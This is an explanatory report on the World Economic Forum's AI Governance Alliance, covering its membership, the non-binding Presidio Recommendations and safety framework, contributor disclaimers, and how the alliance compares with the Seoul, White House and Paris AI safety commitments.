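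Representation from international bodies grew more. Dan Nechita, the only member from the EU institutions in January, had left the European Parliament by October but stayed in the group. The World Economic Forum also lists Gerard de Graaf, the European Commission's digital envoy to the United States; Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament; and the office of the UN's technology envoy.

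Government officials remain rare in the group that discusses technical safeguards. It had none in January 2024. In November 2025 it had one, Dmytro Ovcharenko of Ukraine's digital ministry, who is not on the May 2026 list. None of these later lists includes a US federal, British or Chinese government official.

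## What members agreed to do

Members agreed to attend meetings, join working groups and comment on drafts. No known source shows that membership required any of them to follow rules on how they build, test or sell AI.

### What joining involves

New members' announcements are the best evidence of what members agreed to do. In 2023 Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, said its executives would take part in two of the three working groups. Its chief executive planned to attend the San Francisco summit that November and the Davos meeting in January. The January 2024 safety paper credits Grammarly's chief information security officer, which shows that at least one executive took part.

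The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST joins the World Economic Forum’s AI Governance Alliance* (2023) reports that the institute's chief trust officer, Steve Kelly, attended the summit and, as a member of the safety group, contributed to discussions on safeguards and on how to release models safely. According to Credo AI's announcement, the World Economic Forum "selected" the company as "a key member", and the company would contribute to all three groups.

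Cathy Li of the Forum used the same two sentences to welcome the institute and Credo AI, changing only the name. This looks like a standard text for new members, and it mentions no obligations. The notice about Urs Gasser from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) doesn't mention any either. It describes the three groups but not what he would do in them.

In the most recent example, from July 2026, the engineering company Altimetrik joined the Centre for AI Excellence, which runs the alliance. Salivio (2026), in *Altimetrik joins World Economic Forum AI excellence centre*, reports that the company will contribute its work on AI engineering, data and platforms, particularly ALTi AIOS, a product it sells to large businesses. She doesn't report any duties for the company. She also doesn't mention the alliance, so Altimetrik may belong only to the centre.

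There is no known public charter, membership agreement or signed pledge for the alliance. On the alliance's home page, the World Economic Forum invites organizations to learn how to become partners but gives no conditions. For AI4AI, another of its AI initiatives, the Forum's *Work with us* page links to a contact form for interested organizations. The Forum may therefore have terms for the alliance that it shares only with applicants.

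It is unclear whether a company has to pay for Forum membership before it can join the alliance. *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) puts the annual fee for companies that join the Forum at roughly $75,000 to $758,000. That generally buys the right to send a few executives to Davos, although each also needs a badge. Grammarly joined the Forum's Innovator Community and the alliance at the same time, which suggests that the two memberships are linked for companies, but the ministries and universities in the working groups seem unlikely to have paid anything like these amounts.

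The Forum published terms for joining GAIA, its 2021 alliance. According to Synapse's *WEF launches Global AI Action Alliance* (2021), an organization had to commit to GAIA's mission as an institution and assign at least one executive to a working group. Members would also nominate someone for secondment to the Forum's AI team. These terms were more specific than any known for the present alliance, but they only required members to take part and did not restrict what members could do with their own AI systems.

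### The Presidio Recommendations

The alliance's name appears on many pages of advice, but this advice is not a set of commitments. The 30 Presidio Recommendations came from the April 2023 summit, not from the alliance itself.

The World Economic Forum addresses most of the recommendations to broad categories such as "AI developers", "policy-makers" or "all stakeholders". None of them names a company or sets a deadline, and they vary a lot in how much they ask:

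- Number 13 is probably the most demanding. It asks policy-makers and businesses to create a step-by-step review for AI models, similar to clinical trials, with an independent auditor or international agency to oversee it. It also suggests certification or licensing.
- Number 11 asks AI providers to develop ways for people to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.
- Number 22 asks for support for workers affected by AI, with their "active participation" throughout. The working group lists of January 2024 include no trade union.
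- Number 25 asks readers to "address the transformative influence of generative AI on societal systems", without specifying who should do this or how.

A government that wanted to license AI models could cite number 13 in support. But no company had promised the review, so none broke a promise if it never happened.

### The Presidio AI Framework

In its more technical safety paper of January 2024, the World Economic Forum divides responsibility for generative AI among four groups. Model creators design, train and release a model. Model adapters tailor it to a task, for example by training it further on a company's own documents. Model users interact with it through the creator's interface, and application users use it only through someone else's product.

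The framework's main idea is to "shift left", a term from software engineering for testing a product earlier in its development. The paper gives the example of a person with a legal right to have their data deleted. It is cheaper to deal with this before release, because once a model has learned the data, its creator may have to retrain it at great cost, and a company that has adapted the model will struggle to stop the information from surfacing.

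One safeguard the paper assigns to model creators is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Creators should do this early, especially while fine-tuning and validating the model. The tests should cover attempts to get around the model's restrictions, leaks of personal information, false statements and toxic content. According to the paper, red teaming works better for known weaknesses than for unknown ones.

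At release, creators should document the model and restrict its use, for instance through licences or by blocking harmful requests. Adapters should check whether the model's performance drifts over time and consider watermarking its output.

This is sensible advice, and some developers were already following it. But the framework doesn't specify how many failures in red teaming are too many, or which result should stop a release. The paper also describes safety benefits and problems for five kinds of release, from fully closed to fully open, without recommending any of them. Meta, which wanted open development, had someone in the group, as did companies that keep their models in-house, so members would have found it hard to agree on a firmer position.

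### What the disclaimers mean

The paper has two disclaimers. The one at the front states that the findings result from a process "facilitated and endorsed" by the Forum but do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members, partners and other stakeholders.

The second disclaimer, just before the list of contributors, states that the opinions in the paper "do not necessarily reflect the views of the individuals or organizations" involved or listed. Microsoft's listing is therefore evidence that a Microsoft employee commented on drafts, but not that the company agrees with the framework or promised to follow it.

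Such disclaimers are common in reports with many contributors. They let an engineer or a civil servant comment freely without asking an employer to approve every sentence, which probably makes it easier to recruit people. But they also mean that nobody can hold the employer to the text afterwards.

### Statements of support and promises

Members' public statements are mostly too general to check. The executives quoted in the World Economic Forum's (2024) press release on the papers, like those who endorsed the launch, spoke about what everyone should do. Gary Cohn of IBM said "we all have an obligation to collaborate globally" on ethical guardrails. Paul Daugherty of Accenture said leaders must prioritize inclusive AI. Neither mentioned a change his own company would make.

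There are a few real promises in the January 2024 material, although none of them is a company's promise about its own AI.

**A checklist and a fuller list of safeguards.** The safety paper covers only a few safeguards, and the working group said it would follow up with a fuller list and a checklist for applying the Presidio framework. It named five new techniques as examples of what it would look at. Daniela Rus of MIT, a member of the group, co-wrote the papers cited for two of them, liquid neural networks and BarrierNets. The World Economic Forum's timeline of publications on the alliance's website runs to June 2026, and no title on it matches the list or the checklist. The closest are a September 2025 playbook on responsible AI innovation and three reports on AI agents. These may well contain parts of what the group had in mind.

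Paula Ingabire, the Rwandan minister on the steering committee, promised that Rwanda would hold a summit on AI in Africa at the end of 2024. It took place in Kigali in April 2025 and produced a joint African declaration on AI. This is the clearest case of a member keeping a promise, though the declaration fell short of the unified strategy Ingabire hoped for.

Omar Sultan Al Olama said the United Arab Emirates was "dedicated to developing" a roadmap for AI and the digital economy, "not just for the UAE but for the global good". He gave no date for it and didn't describe its contents. No known publication is clearly the roadmap he promised, but his wording was vague enough that almost any later Emirati strategy could count. The World Economic Forum still displays the quotation on the alliance's website.

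### What some of the same companies signed elsewhere

Companies in the alliance have made more specific commitments elsewhere. The table compares three texts that frontier labs and other AI companies signed between 2024 and 2026.

| Text | Companies that signed | One undertaking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI at first; a few others later | Not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance | None |
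| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | To have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether safety controls work | None; President Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | To build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training | No penalties; mentions oversight by national authorities |

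The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because each company agreed to publish its own safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders could see which companies had published one and how strict it was. However, the companies chose their own thresholds, and the governments at the Paris summit described the commitments as voluntary.

The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that frontier companies should have: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

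*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) calls the measures recommendations and notes that the signatories already had several of them in place. The accord leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

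Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with the nine companies in the table. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI but leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list is probably better, since the Netherlands signed the text.

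Besides the shutdown mechanisms, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This language is stronger than the White House accord's, but the text has no deadlines and no stated consequences for a company that falls short. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), credits several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process, but doesn't mention the Forum or the alliance.

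Membership of the alliance does not reliably predict who signed the three texts. Anthropic signed all three but does not appear on any of the alliance's known lists. OpenAI, which has a seat on the steering committee, also signed all three. Google and Meta have seats on the committee too but did not sign the Paris Call.

Like the alliance's papers, the three texts have no penalties, but they attach named companies to particular actions. If OpenAI turned out to have no means of shutting down a model during training, critics could quote its own undertaking against it. They couldn't do the same with the Presidio AI Framework, which credits no OpenAI staff and has a disclaimer for its listed contributors.

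Recommendation 13 of 2023, which was general advice, and the White House accord of 2026, which chief executives signed, both call for independent auditors. There is no evidence that the accord's provision came from the recommendation, and many people were calling for outside audits in those years.

### Criticism of such forums, and the replies

Critics complain that bodies like the alliance give companies influence over public decisions. They also complain that companies gain credibility from these bodies while giving very little in return.

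Gleckman's criticism of the Forum's Global Redesign Initiative is of the first kind, though he wrote it seven years before the alliance existed. Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on the Forum summarizes similar allegations of "corporate capture" of democratic institutions, along with complaints about unclear membership criteria. Both concern the Forum in general, but the membership complaints fit the alliance well, because the Forum has published little about how to join it.

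The second complaint comes up in the reaction to the Paris Call. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and also notes the absence of shared limits on risk. CeSIA was not talking about the alliance, but its objection seems to apply there with more force, because the companies in Paris at least signed something.

Members' announcements support the complaint about credibility to some extent. Credo AI promoted its governance software in its announcement, and Altimetrik promoted ALTi AIOS when it joined the centre. Grammarly said its partnership with the Forum supported its efforts "to take a global leadership position" in AI development. This is ordinary corporate publicity, but all three companies gained an association with responsible AI, and none reported taking on an obligation beyond contributing time and expertise.

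The evidence for influence over governments is weaker. Companies supplied most of the working group members in January 2024 and most of the business paper's case studies, which gave them influence over the Forum's advice. No law or policy is known to have changed because of the alliance.

Defenders of voluntary forums reply that these forums include people who would otherwise have no say. Governments endorsed the general idea in the statement from the February 2025 summit, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, which recognizes a need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on AI governance. Li defends this alliance in particular, arguing that the Forum can use its position as a convener to help the Global South, where several grassroots projects are already trying to widen access to AI. Kelly, the Institute for Security and Technology's representative in the alliance, praised its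 mix of "geographies, industries, sectors, and roles".

The White House accord involved one government and six American companies. The alliance has included ministers and officials from much smaller countries, such as Rwanda, Armenia and Estonia. Most such countries seem unlikely to negotiate directly with Google or Meta over the design of AI systems. Academics who could not sign a pledge on behalf of their universities can also still comment on drafts.

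Yet a forum can include smaller states without giving up commitments. Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Microsoft. The reply also describes only part of the alliance. It fits the governance group fairly well, but not the safety group, where government officials have been almost entirely absent.
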